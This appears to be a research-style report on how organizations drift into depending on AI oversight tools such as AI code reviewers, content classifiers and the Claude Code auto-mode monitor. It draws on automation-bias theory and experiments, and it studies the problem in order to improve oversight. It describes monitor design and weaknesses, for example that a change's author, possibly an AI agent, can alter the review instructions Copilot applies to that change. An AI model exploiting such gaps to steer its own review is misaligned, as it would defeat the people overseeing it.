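# How organizations come to depend on AI oversight tools without deciding to

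## Monitors, reviewers and classifiers, and what it means to depend on one

An oversight tool is software that checks the work of people or machines and flags, blocks or approves it. Spam filters are an old example. Many newer tools run on AI models, and organizations use them to review code before release, sort posts on social networks and, increasingly, monitor other AI systems. An organization usually adds such a tool as an extra check alongside the people who already do the checking. Those people may then check less, until the tool does most of the checking. Sometimes a manager has considered and approved that change, but in other cases nobody has, and the organization finds out how much it depends on the tool when the tool fails.

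### Three everyday tools

Programmers usually submit new code for a shared product as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the main code (Meta calls this a "diff"). An AI reviewer is a model that reads such a piece of work and comments on it or approves it. One example is *Code Review* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It uses several AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, to read the change in parallel. Each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a further step checks the possible problems they find against how the code actually behaves. Those that pass the check appear as comments on the relevant lines, marked by severity. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

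A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as allowed and not allowed. Meta runs classifiers over the billions of daily posts on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company removes millions of posts and accounts daily, mostly without human involvement and often before anyone has seen them.

A monitor watches a system's actions or outputs and reports suspicious ones. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands and edit files on a programmer's computer, and it originally asked permission first. In the newer "auto mode", a classifier reads the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as "acting as a substitute for a human approver". The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that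 a persuasive but wrong rationale cannot sway the decision. The categories overlap here, because the classifier is used as a monitor and blocks actions as well as reporting them.

### Four roles

How much an organization relies on an oversight tool depends on what happens after the tool returns a result. You can't tell much about that from the kind of tool it bought.

When a tool only advises, people still do the whole check themselves, and the tool's comments are an extra. Anthropic launched its code reviewer in this role, and *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that approving a change is "still a human call". If the tool misses a bug, the human reviewer is as likely to find it as before the tool was introduced.

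A tool may instead determine what people look at. Meta ranks posts for its human reviewers by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the posts are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. People still judge each post that reaches them, but a harmful post near the bottom of the queue may cause harm before anyone opens it, even though no person chose to leave it up.

In a third arrangement, the tool's approval stands unless someone objects. GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, introduced this option for its AI reviewer, Copilot, in September 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's approval can count toward the number of approvals a project requires. If a project requires only one, Copilot can supply it, and a colleague with doubts has to object before the code is merged.

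Finally, a tool may approve actions on its own. When the auto mode classifier passes an action, the action runs at once. Anthropic designed the system to bring in a person after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Only blocks trigger this, so a dangerous action that the classifier wrongly passes never reaches a person this way.

### How a role changes while the settings stay the same

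Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A tool can therefore take on a new role because the people around it change how they behave.

A team might install Anthropic's code reviewer, which always reports its result to GitHub as "neutral" and so can never block a merge. In the first weeks, the team would read every change in full. A year later, its members might read closely where the tool has commented and skim the rest. The tool's comments would then determine what people look at, and a lack of comments would serve as approval for changes that nobody really reads. This could happen without anyone changing a setting, while the team's handbook still says that a person reviews all code. The habit also makes failed reviews easy to miss. Anthropic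 documents that when a review crashes or runs out of time, the tool still returns the neutral result and posts no findings. The check's title mentions the error, but a programmer who glances only for comments will see none, just as with clean code.

Vendors can also change a tool's role. According to GitHub's manual earlier in 2026, Copilot "always" left a comment and never an approval. In the current manual, commenting is the default, and an administrator must turn on real approvals. The September update also added an "approval assessment" to every Copilot review, even in projects that had left approvals off. The assessment has no formal force, but it shows a verdict to busy reviewers who previously saw only comments.

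According to the same manual, Copilot takes a project's custom review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. GitHub presents this as a way to try out new instructions before merging them. It also lets whoever writes a change, whether a person or an AI agent, alter the instructions for reviewing that change, which matters more when AI writes the code.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator had already set a different default. Anthropic made this decision formally, arguing for it in public and publishing its tests. But a small firm whose programmers use those plans may have no record of anyone agreeing that a classifier should replace their permission clicks. Anthropic kept auto mode optional at first on its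 Enterprise plan, to give administrators time to review it.

Meta deliberately separates its written policy from the role of its software. Meta (2022) described a model that only predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech. Another system then determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers. By changing the rules in that second system, Meta could give the classifier far more power without altering the model or the Community Standards. In March 2026 the company announced a shift of this general kind, toward more advanced AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* states, "The only thing changing is the way we enforce these policies." It adds that AI would take the lead only where it had consistently done better than the existing systems in all of the company's tests.

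### Approval, reliance and dependence

An approval point is a recorded moment when someone with authority agrees that a tool may take over a check. Meta's condition describes one in advance. GitHub's switch creates one each time an administrator turns it on, and its scope can be quite precise because the administrator can limit Copilot's approvals to certain parts of the code. The record shows that someone agreed, but not whether that person tested anything first.

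Informal reliance means that people act as if a tool performs a check, although no one assigned it that role at an approval point. This is close to the opposite of human oversight as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it. In that definition, oversight is deliberate and "does not arise incidentally". An organization has to name the people who do it, train them and give them a place in its structure. Approving a tool also does not settle how people may use it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study on critical infrastructure, reports a concern about staff using approved tools in ways that "hadn't been assessed or approved".

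An organization depends on an oversight tool if losing the tool would leave it catching fewer errors than it did before adopting it. Suppose that 100 faulty code changes arrive each month and that human reviewers used to catch 70. The team adds an AI reviewer, people read less, and together they now catch 85. Then the tool goes offline. If the reviewers go back to catching 70, the team relied on the tool without depending on it. If they catch only 50, because they are out of practice or because half of them have moved to other jobs, the team depends on it.

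In that example, the dependent team did better than before for as long as the tool ran. A different team might catch only 60 with its tool, because the tool is mediocre and people stopped reading, but recover to 70 the day the tool is gone. That team is worse off with the tool but doesn't depend on it. So dependence alone doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong, and an organization can choose it openly, with a backup plan.

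### When trust is justified

People depend on elevators and smoke alarms, mostly with good reason, and they can have good reason to depend on an oversight tool too. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. One can exist without the other, so a hurried reviewer may rely on a tool that she does not much trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See also describe disuse, which happens when people trust automation too little, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

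Lee and See add that trust should be specific to a function. An AI reviewer might be excellent at spotting passwords left in code but poor at spotting flaws in how a payment system handles refunds. A team can sensibly rely on it for the passwords. If the same team has quietly stopped checking refunds as well, it is trusting the reviewer with a job that nobody has evidence it can do.

Justified trust therefore requires a good tool, but also that somebody knows the organization relies on it and that somebody has tested that reliance. One common test is shadow mode, in which the tool runs alongside the existing check without its verdict taking effect, so the two can be compared. This tests the tool, but not whether the people working alongside it still check anything. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the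 appearance of human control while actual control weakens, and recommends examining whether reviewers have the time, expertise and authority to change an outcome. Test results also become outdated. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, calls for organizations to reassess their patterns of reliance periodically as systems change or grow.

### Errors of the tool and errors of the people beside it

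Recall is the share of real problems that a check catches. A tool that flags 18 of 20 dangerous actions has a recall of 90%, and the two it lets through are its misses, or false negatives.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check wrongly flags. When problems are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose those 20 dangerous actions are among 1,000, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of the 980 harmless ones. People then get 49 false alarms along with 18 real ones, so nearly three in four alerts waste their time.

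A stricter setting on a given tool usually catches more dangerous actions but also flags more harmless ones. Anthropic's auto mode handles this tradeoff in two stages. A fast filter that leans toward blocking checks each action that reaches the classifier, and a slower stage then uses step-by-step reasoning to reconsider only the actions the filter flagged. The slower stage removes most of the false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

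People who work alongside such tools are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides it into two kinds of error. A person commits an omission error by failing to notice a problem because the automation did not detect it, and a commission error by following the automation's advice when the advice is wrong. Omission errors are usually the greater concern when reliance is informal, because a person can miss a bug without taking any action, which leaves little trace.

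Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. A complacent reviewer assumes that nothing is wrong when the tool raises no alert. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two together after researchers had long studied them mostly apart. In alert fatigue, people respond less and less to alerts because there are many and most prove unimportant. Users of AI agents can develop a similar problem, approval fatigue, when an agent keeps asking for permission and they stop reading what they approve. In such cases a person is formally in charge, but "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight", as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

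Replacing a tired human reviewer with another AI model raises the problem of shared errors, which are mistakes that two checkers make on the same items. If two checkers each miss 20 faults in 100 and their misses are unrelated, together they should miss about 4. If both miss the same 20, the second checker adds nothing, however high its measured recall. The risk is easy to see when the same model, or a close relative, reviews the code that a model wrote.

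### What different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments give the clearest evidence of cause, because researchers plant the errors and so know the right answers, and they can vary the tool while holding the task constant. But participants usually work for an hour or two on something that is not their job, and informal reliance may take months to develop.

Records from code repositories and alert systems cover real work over long periods, but they seldom show whether people were right to click what they did. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, a study of alerts in a medical records system, acknowledges that clinicians override many alerts for good reasons that the records do not capture, and that the researchers did not review cases by hand to separate good overrides from bad ones.

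Cases in which a tool stopped working come closest to a direct test of dependence, because they show what happens without the tool. Such cases are rare, and other changes tend to accompany an outage or withdrawal. Tests of one AI model checking another can measure recall and shared errors exactly, but they leave out how people in an organization decide how much to read. AI developers' own documents describe how the companies actually use these tools, sometimes in great detail, but the companies choose what to publish. Surveys record how people describe their habits, and people may make those habits sound better than they are. Laws and written policies establish who has to approve or oversee a tool, but an auditor would have to check on site whether anyone does.

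## Theories of how reliance grows without a decision

The main theories of how people stop checking predate AI reviewers. They come from studies of industrial plants, a capsized ferry, a space shuttle, a shootdown over Iraq and the guards at nuclear sites. They differ on many points, including whether the people who stop checking are bored, hurried or fairly sensible.

### The person left watching

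In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stayed on as a backup. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may handle the controls like a beginner. His knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly can't do that. Yet he steps in just when the plant is behaving strangely and the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported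 a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. She argued that operators won't notice once the automation has worked acceptably for a long time. A classic solution is to make them keep a log, but she observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People who are required to click "approve" can likewise do so without noticing what they are approving.

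Bainbridge thought even an alert operator could not properly check a computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it makes those decisions better than he does, and he can't follow them as they happen, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A programmer is in a similar position when an AI agent has written a code change and an AI reviewer has approved it, because she has followed neither the writing nor the review.

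In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments up to 2010 and attributed lapses in monitoring to how people divide their attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People neglect the automated task because it seems to take care of itself. Their model also includes a feedback loop. When someone checks less and nothing bad follows, because the tool is usually right, she becomes more willing to skip the next check. Noticing a failure makes her less willing to skip it. On this account, people should check least when the tool is very reliable and they are very busy, and a tool that occasionally fails visibly should keep them more alert than one that almost never does.

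### Pressure and small steps

Pressure is central to Rasmussen's explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), whereas Bainbridge's operator could lose his skills even in a well-staffed plant with no deadlines. Rasmussen pictured all the ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Beyond the first the company goes broke, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Workers constantly try small variations and discover which take less effort, while managers push to lower costs. Both pressures move the work away from the first two edges and toward the third. Rasmussen compared the small variations to the jostling of gas molecules, with the pressures giving them an overall direction.

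Backup defenses make this movement harder to see. Rasmussen noted that when one of several defenses lapses, there is "no immediate, visible effect". How far one person can safely relax depends on whether other people have kept up their own defenses, and she usually can't tell. A programmer might skim a change because she expects the AI reviewer to catch any serious bug. The engineers who adjust the AI reviewer might accept a few more misses because they expect a programmer to read everything. Either group would be right if the other remained as careful as before.

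Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers, schedule and harbors had each made choices that were reasonable given what they could see, but none of them could see the whole system. Rasmussen also reported that in his field studies it was "very difficult to isolate proper decisions". People who know their work well choose among familiar options by habit, without analyzing the situation. People who skim without experiencing it as a decision will not think to ask permission.

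In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and its contractor, through a series of decisions, came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets before the 1986 accident that killed seven astronauts. The designers had not expected hot gas to erode the seals. When engineers found erosion after an early flight, they acknowledged the risk, studied it, concluded that there was enough margin and formally accepted it. After the shuttle flew again and returned, engineers judged later damage against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

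In Vaughan's case, officials approved the risk at each step, which shows that approval points don't necessarily prevent drift. A software company could let an AI reviewer approve spelling corrections on its own, then changes to test files, then small changes to the product, and properly record each decision. Each request to extend the reviewer's authority would seem modest compared with the last, and no one would ever have considered the combined change.

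Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people, while an American radar plane was monitoring the area. Snook uses the term "practical drift" for the slow separation of practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for units that must coordinate closely. In quiet periods the units mostly work apart, and each adapts the rules to its own tasks, usually without harm. When something makes them depend on one another again, each unit acts as though the others still followed the original rules. Snook's account suggests looking for problems where one team relies on another. For example, a security department may drop one of its own tests because the engineering handbook says a person reads every change, even though that may no longer be true.

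### Why a second check can weaken the first

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could leave the sites less secure.

A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats all the parts of a system at once. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, uses the example of an aircraft. More engines make it less likely that all will stop, but more likely that at least one will catch fire and destroy the plane. With guards, the equivalent is an insider who works for the attackers. An AI reviewer with access to a company's entire code base likewise gives attackers one more thing to take over.

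Social shirking is closer to this subject. People who know that someone else is also on duty may do less themselves. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 70% of bad changes. Two such reviewers with unrelated misses would catch 91%. But if each catches only 45% because the other is there, the pair catches just under 70%, slightly less than one reviewer did alone, and the second check does more harm if they relax further.

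Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. A team might release code twice as often because it now has a second check.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force to test these ideas. As the force outgrew its supervisors' ability to control it, security rose, then fell before reaching the target. Administrators responded by hiring more guards until the budget ran out. Social shirking wasted effort and made the problem worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire, but it did leave the system exposed to common-mode errors. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is internally consistent, but contains no data on real guards.

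Several engineers and policy scholars thought Sagan had gone too far. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan's warning overemphasized the pitfalls of backup systems. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards shouldn't be treated as machine parts that don't affect one another's performance, and extended the point to almost any safety-critical task with several people on it. But adding guards can still help even if each one becomes less effective. Whether it does depends on the size of the drop, which needs to be measured for AI reviewers.

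### Where the theories conflict

The accounts disagree about whether people rely on automation more when they are busy. Parasuraman and Manzey's account implies that they do, but Bainbridge quoted an older finding that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and "much more often stepped in" when loads were heavy. Differences in setting may partly explain the conflict. Someone with a single hard task may take it back from the computer, while someone with five tasks may leave alone the one that seems to be going well. Code review is usually closer to the second case, since reviewers also have their own code to write.

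Rasmussen's and Bainbridge's theories also imply different remedies. Giving reviewers twice the time would relieve the pressure in Rasmussen's model, but it would do much less about Bainbridge's problem, because a person watching something that rarely fails still gets bored and out of practice, even with more time. For that reason, Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could hold people back for long, since a campaign works only while someone keeps pushing it. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practice near it.

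Sagan disagrees with a whole school of researchers. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) groups him with the normal accident theorists, who expect serious accidents in complex systems with little slack and suspect that extra safeguards add to the complexity. The rival school studied organizations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft carriers, and credited overlapping checks with part of that success. Dulac, Marais and Leveson think the rival school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The two schools might agree about an AI reviewer if they knew whether the people working alongside it still read the code.

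None of these theories was designed for a workplace where AI agents produce the work, and a simpler mechanism may matter as much in that setting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers. This "oversight saturation" can happen even when reviewers are neither bored nor too trusting. If a team of reviewers can carefully read 10,000 changes a month, it might catch 70% of the bad ones. If AI agents then raise the total to 30,000, the team can read only a third of them with the same care, and will catch about 23% of all the bad changes. Training the reviewers to be more skeptical of AI would not help much, because they still would not have time to read the rest.

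### From an extra check to a paper one

These accounts fit together into one sequence, although none describes all of it, and an organization may stop partway. It begins when a team adds an AI reviewer as an extra. Someone probably approves this, but only as a purchase, by reviewing the cost, the privacy terms and the tool's access to the code. Because the existing check stays in place, nobody has to ask who will stop doing what.

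The tool then finds real bugs, including some that people had missed, and builds up a good record over months without any event that would call for a meeting. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* uses the term "calibration debt" for the gap that can open during such a period between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. The paper presents the term as a way of thinking about the risk, not as a measurement of it.

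Next, people check less. A reviewer who used to spend fifteen minutes on a change now spends six. She has broken no rule, because the handbook requires a review but doesn't specify how long it should take. She may not have noticed the difference, and her manager can't see it because the approval looks the same in the records.

Managers then adjust staffing and deadlines to the new pace. They formally approve these changes, but without considering whether to depend on the tool. For example, a manager sees that reviews no longer hold up releases and moves two of six reviewers to another project. She checks whether four people can handle the queue, and the figures show that they can, but nobody asks whether they could do it without the tool. After this step, going back costs money because slower reviews no longer fit the schedule.

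Reviewers' skill declines even less noticeably, and at no point could anyone have refused permission for it. Experienced reviewers get less practice at finding serious bugs, and some leave. Their replacements learned to review with the tool's comments already on the page.

The old check remains only on paper. Removing the rule that a person reviews every change would require approval, and probably an awkward discussion, so the rule stays in the handbook and the company keeps showing it to auditors and customers. This is the "fictional human oversight" described in the previous section. It can do more harm than an acknowledged gap because, as Snook's theory explains, other teams plan around a check they believe is still there.

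### What 10,000 changes look like

Reliance on a tool can grow without anyone noticing. Suppose a company handles 10,000 code changes, of which 200 are bad. Human reviewers without a tool catch 70% of the bad changes, so 60 reach the product. The company then adds a tool that catches 80% of bad changes, leaving 40 for the reviewers to find.

| Arrangement | Bad changes that reach people | Share that people catch | Bad changes that escape |
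|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| Tool works, people attentive | 40 | 70% | 12 |
| Tool works, people inattentive | 40 | 20% | 32 |
| Tool fails, people inattentive | 200 | 20% | 160 |
| Tool fails, people attentive | 200 | 70% | 60 |

If people keep reading changes as they did before, 12 bad changes escape. If their catch rate drops to 20%, 32 escape. A manager who compares this with the 60 that escaped before the company bought the tool will correctly conclude that the tool has nearly halved the problem. But if the tool then fails, 160 escape, which is 100 more than before the purchase.

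Even if people stopped reading altogether, only 40 bad changes would escape while the tool worked, so the total can't climb back to 60. The same holds whenever a tool on its own catches at least as many bad changes as people used to. The usual reports don't show what people would catch without the tool.

The tool also changes what reviewing feels like, because bad changes fall from 2% of what people see to about 0.4%. If 20 reviewers share the work, each now sees two bad changes per period instead of ten. An attentive reviewer will catch one or two of those, while an inattentive one will catch one about every two and a half periods and get little sign of what she missed.

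The figures rest on the assumptions that the tool runs before people review the changes, that its catches are fixed or withdrawn, and that it raises no false alarms. The number of bad changes is also assumed to stay constant, although programmers who expect the tool to catch their mistakes may submit more of them. Reviewers are assumed not to become more attentive immediately when the tool fails. The most doubtful assumption is that the bad changes the tool misses are no harder for people to catch than other bad changes. Suppose attentive reviewers still catch 70% of all bad changes but only 20% of those that the tool misses, because both struggle with the same subtle bugs. Then 32 escape, as with the inattentive team, but only 60 escape when the tool fails. The two companies would have identical records until the tool failed, even though only one depended on it.

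### Drift or good sense

Perhaps the reviewers are right to read less. Before the tool arrived, they read about 71 changes for every bad one they caught. With the tool in place, attentive reviewers read about 350 for every bad one they catch. Few managers would accept that without asking whether the time could do more good elsewhere, such as in studying a system's design before anyone writes the code. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made the general version of this objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Even an ideal observer can't look everywhere, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. To prove complacency, a researcher has to establish how often people ought to look and then find that they look less often.

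The example strengthens the objection. Even if the inattentive team never regains its old catch rate, it still lets through fewer bad changes overall than it did without the tool. This holds as long as the tool is down less than about 22% of the time, and very few commercial tools are down that often.

That calculation assumes that all bad changes are equally harmful and arrive at a steady rate. The result would be worse if an attacker waited for the tool to fail, or if one missed change could ruin the company. The calculation also assumes that the tool either works or doesn't. If a team starts using a new AI model to write code, the kinds of bugs may change, and the tool's catch rate might fall from 80% to 40% with no outage at all. Attentive people would then let 36 bad changes through, and inattentive people 96. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" because automation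 can hide a developing fault until it is beyond control, and an AI reviewer that keeps posting plausible comments while missing more bugs does not fail obviously.

Approval records can't show whether people have drifted into relying on an AI system or have good reason to rely on it. As *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* points out, people may approve most of a system's outputs unchanged because the system is very good or because the review is "ceremonial". Shorter review times are also ambiguous, since they could result from drift or from a sensible reallocation of attention.

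A better test is whether people adjust their attention to the evidence about the tool. If they have moved their effort sensibly, the time they saved should show up in other work, and they should still catch the kinds of bugs the tool is known to miss. They should also read more closely when they learn that the tool is down or that its catch rate has fallen. If they read every change equally lightly, and keep doing so after the tool gets worse, they have drifted. Laboratory experiments have tested parts of this by varying the reliability of an automated aid and observing how people respond.

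A company can run a small version by planting known faults after the tool's check and counting how many the reviewers find. Twenty faults would be enough to separate the two teams in the example, since attentive reviewers would catch about 14 and inattentive ones about 4. The company should tell reviewers afterward which faults it planted, because reviewers who keep finding them may blame the tool for missing them. Bainbridge warned against deliberately raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

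## Experiments on people who work with an automated checker

If the attention theories are right, people should check an automated aid least when they are busy and the aid seems dependable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, with 40 people and a PC-based flight simulator. Over four 30-minute sessions, the participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

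After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine kept changing. But when participants only had to monitor the routine, they caught failures very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference. A programmer who reviews changes between stretches of writing her own code is more like the participants who had other tasks. The sessions lasted only about half an hour, so the monitoring-only result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's claim that people can't watch a quiet display for much longer than that.

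An AI reviewer can look steady in this way while it misses more bugs. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### What one aid gave and took away

Everyone in that experiment had automation. To find out whether an aid makes people miss things they would otherwise have noticed, researchers also need a group without one. Skitka described an experiment that included such a group in *Automation*, a report to NASA. She published the experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999.

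Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. The flights contained 100 events in total, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, and students had to respond to each by pressing a particular button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers had told its users that it could fail in these ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

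Students with the aid did better overall than students without it, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though a glance at the instruments would have shown that the instructions were wrong.

| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
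|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The unaided students never received the wrong instructions, so their figure for those six events is what remains of their total. On the unannounced events, Skitka counted any button press as noticing the event, which makes both groups look slightly better in that row.

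The aid therefore helped overall, but it also caused a kind of error that rarely occurred without it. It was wrong on 12 events in 100. If students had behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, it would have stopped helping once it was wrong on about 20 in 100. This estimate treats every event as equally serious, whereas a pilot or a bank would treat some as more serious than others.

Students who used the aid underestimated it, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. This illustrates Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

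Although the aided students skipped some checking, their steering did not improve significantly, and they found the session just as hard as the unaided students did. Steering ran continuously and needed the most attention, so it should have improved if they had sensibly shifted their attention away from checking. The skipped checking therefore looks more like drift than a sensible reallocation, although steering scores varied so widely that a modest gain could have gone undetected.

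### Experienced readers and rare targets

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so results from professionals are stronger evidence. Radiologists have worked with computer aids for decades. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues compared professional mammogram readers who had a computer marking suspicious areas with others who didn't. Readers with the computer found fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked than readers without it did. This is the same omission error that participants made in Skitka's simulator.

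Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested commission errors in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy, so these gaps don't show how much wrong suggestions lowered it compared with working unaided. The most experienced readers clearly resisted bad advice better, but they still followed it often.

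People may also miss more targets when targets are rare, whether or not they trust a machine. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search pictures of cluttered objects for a target, much as an airport screener does. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "nothing here" and give up the search sooner.

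An oversight tool that works well leaves fewer problems for reviewers to find, as in the earlier example of 10,000 code changes. Reviewers might then miss a larger share of those problems simply because they are rare, even if the reviewers didn't know the tool existed.

### Where code reviewers look

The closest laboratory test of AI code review is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 29 developers, who averaged 11 years' programming experience, to review programs of 75 to 528 lines containing planted problems, which ranged from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic bugs. The developers wrote a third of their 72 reviews from scratch. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which then ran on GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. For the rest, they started from a review that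 covered every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers that it was automatic.

ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from those reviews handed in reviews that covered a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone.

If the developers had kept their usual catch rate on the problems that ChatGPT missed, they would have found half of the remaining 58%, for a combined figure of about 71%. They seem to have found only about one in seven of those problems. The estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and some of what ChatGPT missed may have been hard for people too. But ChatGPT also missed some glaring bugs, such as code in one program that used base 8 when converting numbers to base 16.

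Developers showed no sign of putting in less effort when they started from ChatGPT's comments. Those reviews took 56 minutes on average, against 42 minutes for reviews from scratch, though the difference was not statistically significant. The developers' confidence was also about the same. But they concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on, and all their reviews together covered 371 distinct lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone. For one number-conversion program, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while another three who had ChatGPT's review raised only three such issues.

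That loss of variety could matter a good deal to a team that requires two people to approve each change. The second reviewer is useful mainly because she looks in different places from the first. If both start from the same AI comments, they will miss more of the same problems, even if they never speak to each other. The team could not detect this from review time, because these developers worked as long as ever.

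Reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments raised 11.8 issues on average, compared with 7.7 for reviews written from scratch, and developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. But when two outside developers rated the severity of the issues on a three-point scale, the planted problems averaged 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional finds averaged 1.6. Much of the gain was therefore in minor issues, and the programmer receiving the review had a longer one to read.

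The reviews that covered every planted problem show what a much better tool could do. Developers kept nearly all the comments in them, so their final reviews usually covered every planted problem too. They also raised more than five other issues on average, so they kept looking even when given a full list of the planted problems. They saved no time, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. AI reviewers have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and a current one would presumably fall somewhere between GPT-4 and these complete reviews. A team using one could get far better results than its members could alone, while finding very little of what the tool misses.

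The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, so its estimates are imprecise. The best estimate is that ChatGPT's review did not change the odds that a developer would report a planted problem, but the data are compatible with anything from halving those odds to doubling them. The shift in where people looked is easier to believe, partly because reviewers' attention is easy to steer. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which the 106 participants were more likely to find a bug if its file came earlier in the review.

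### Overseeing an agent that writes the code

In Tufano's experiment, the researchers had altered human-written code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent that wrote the code. Each participant worked through several Python tasks. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automated checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed.

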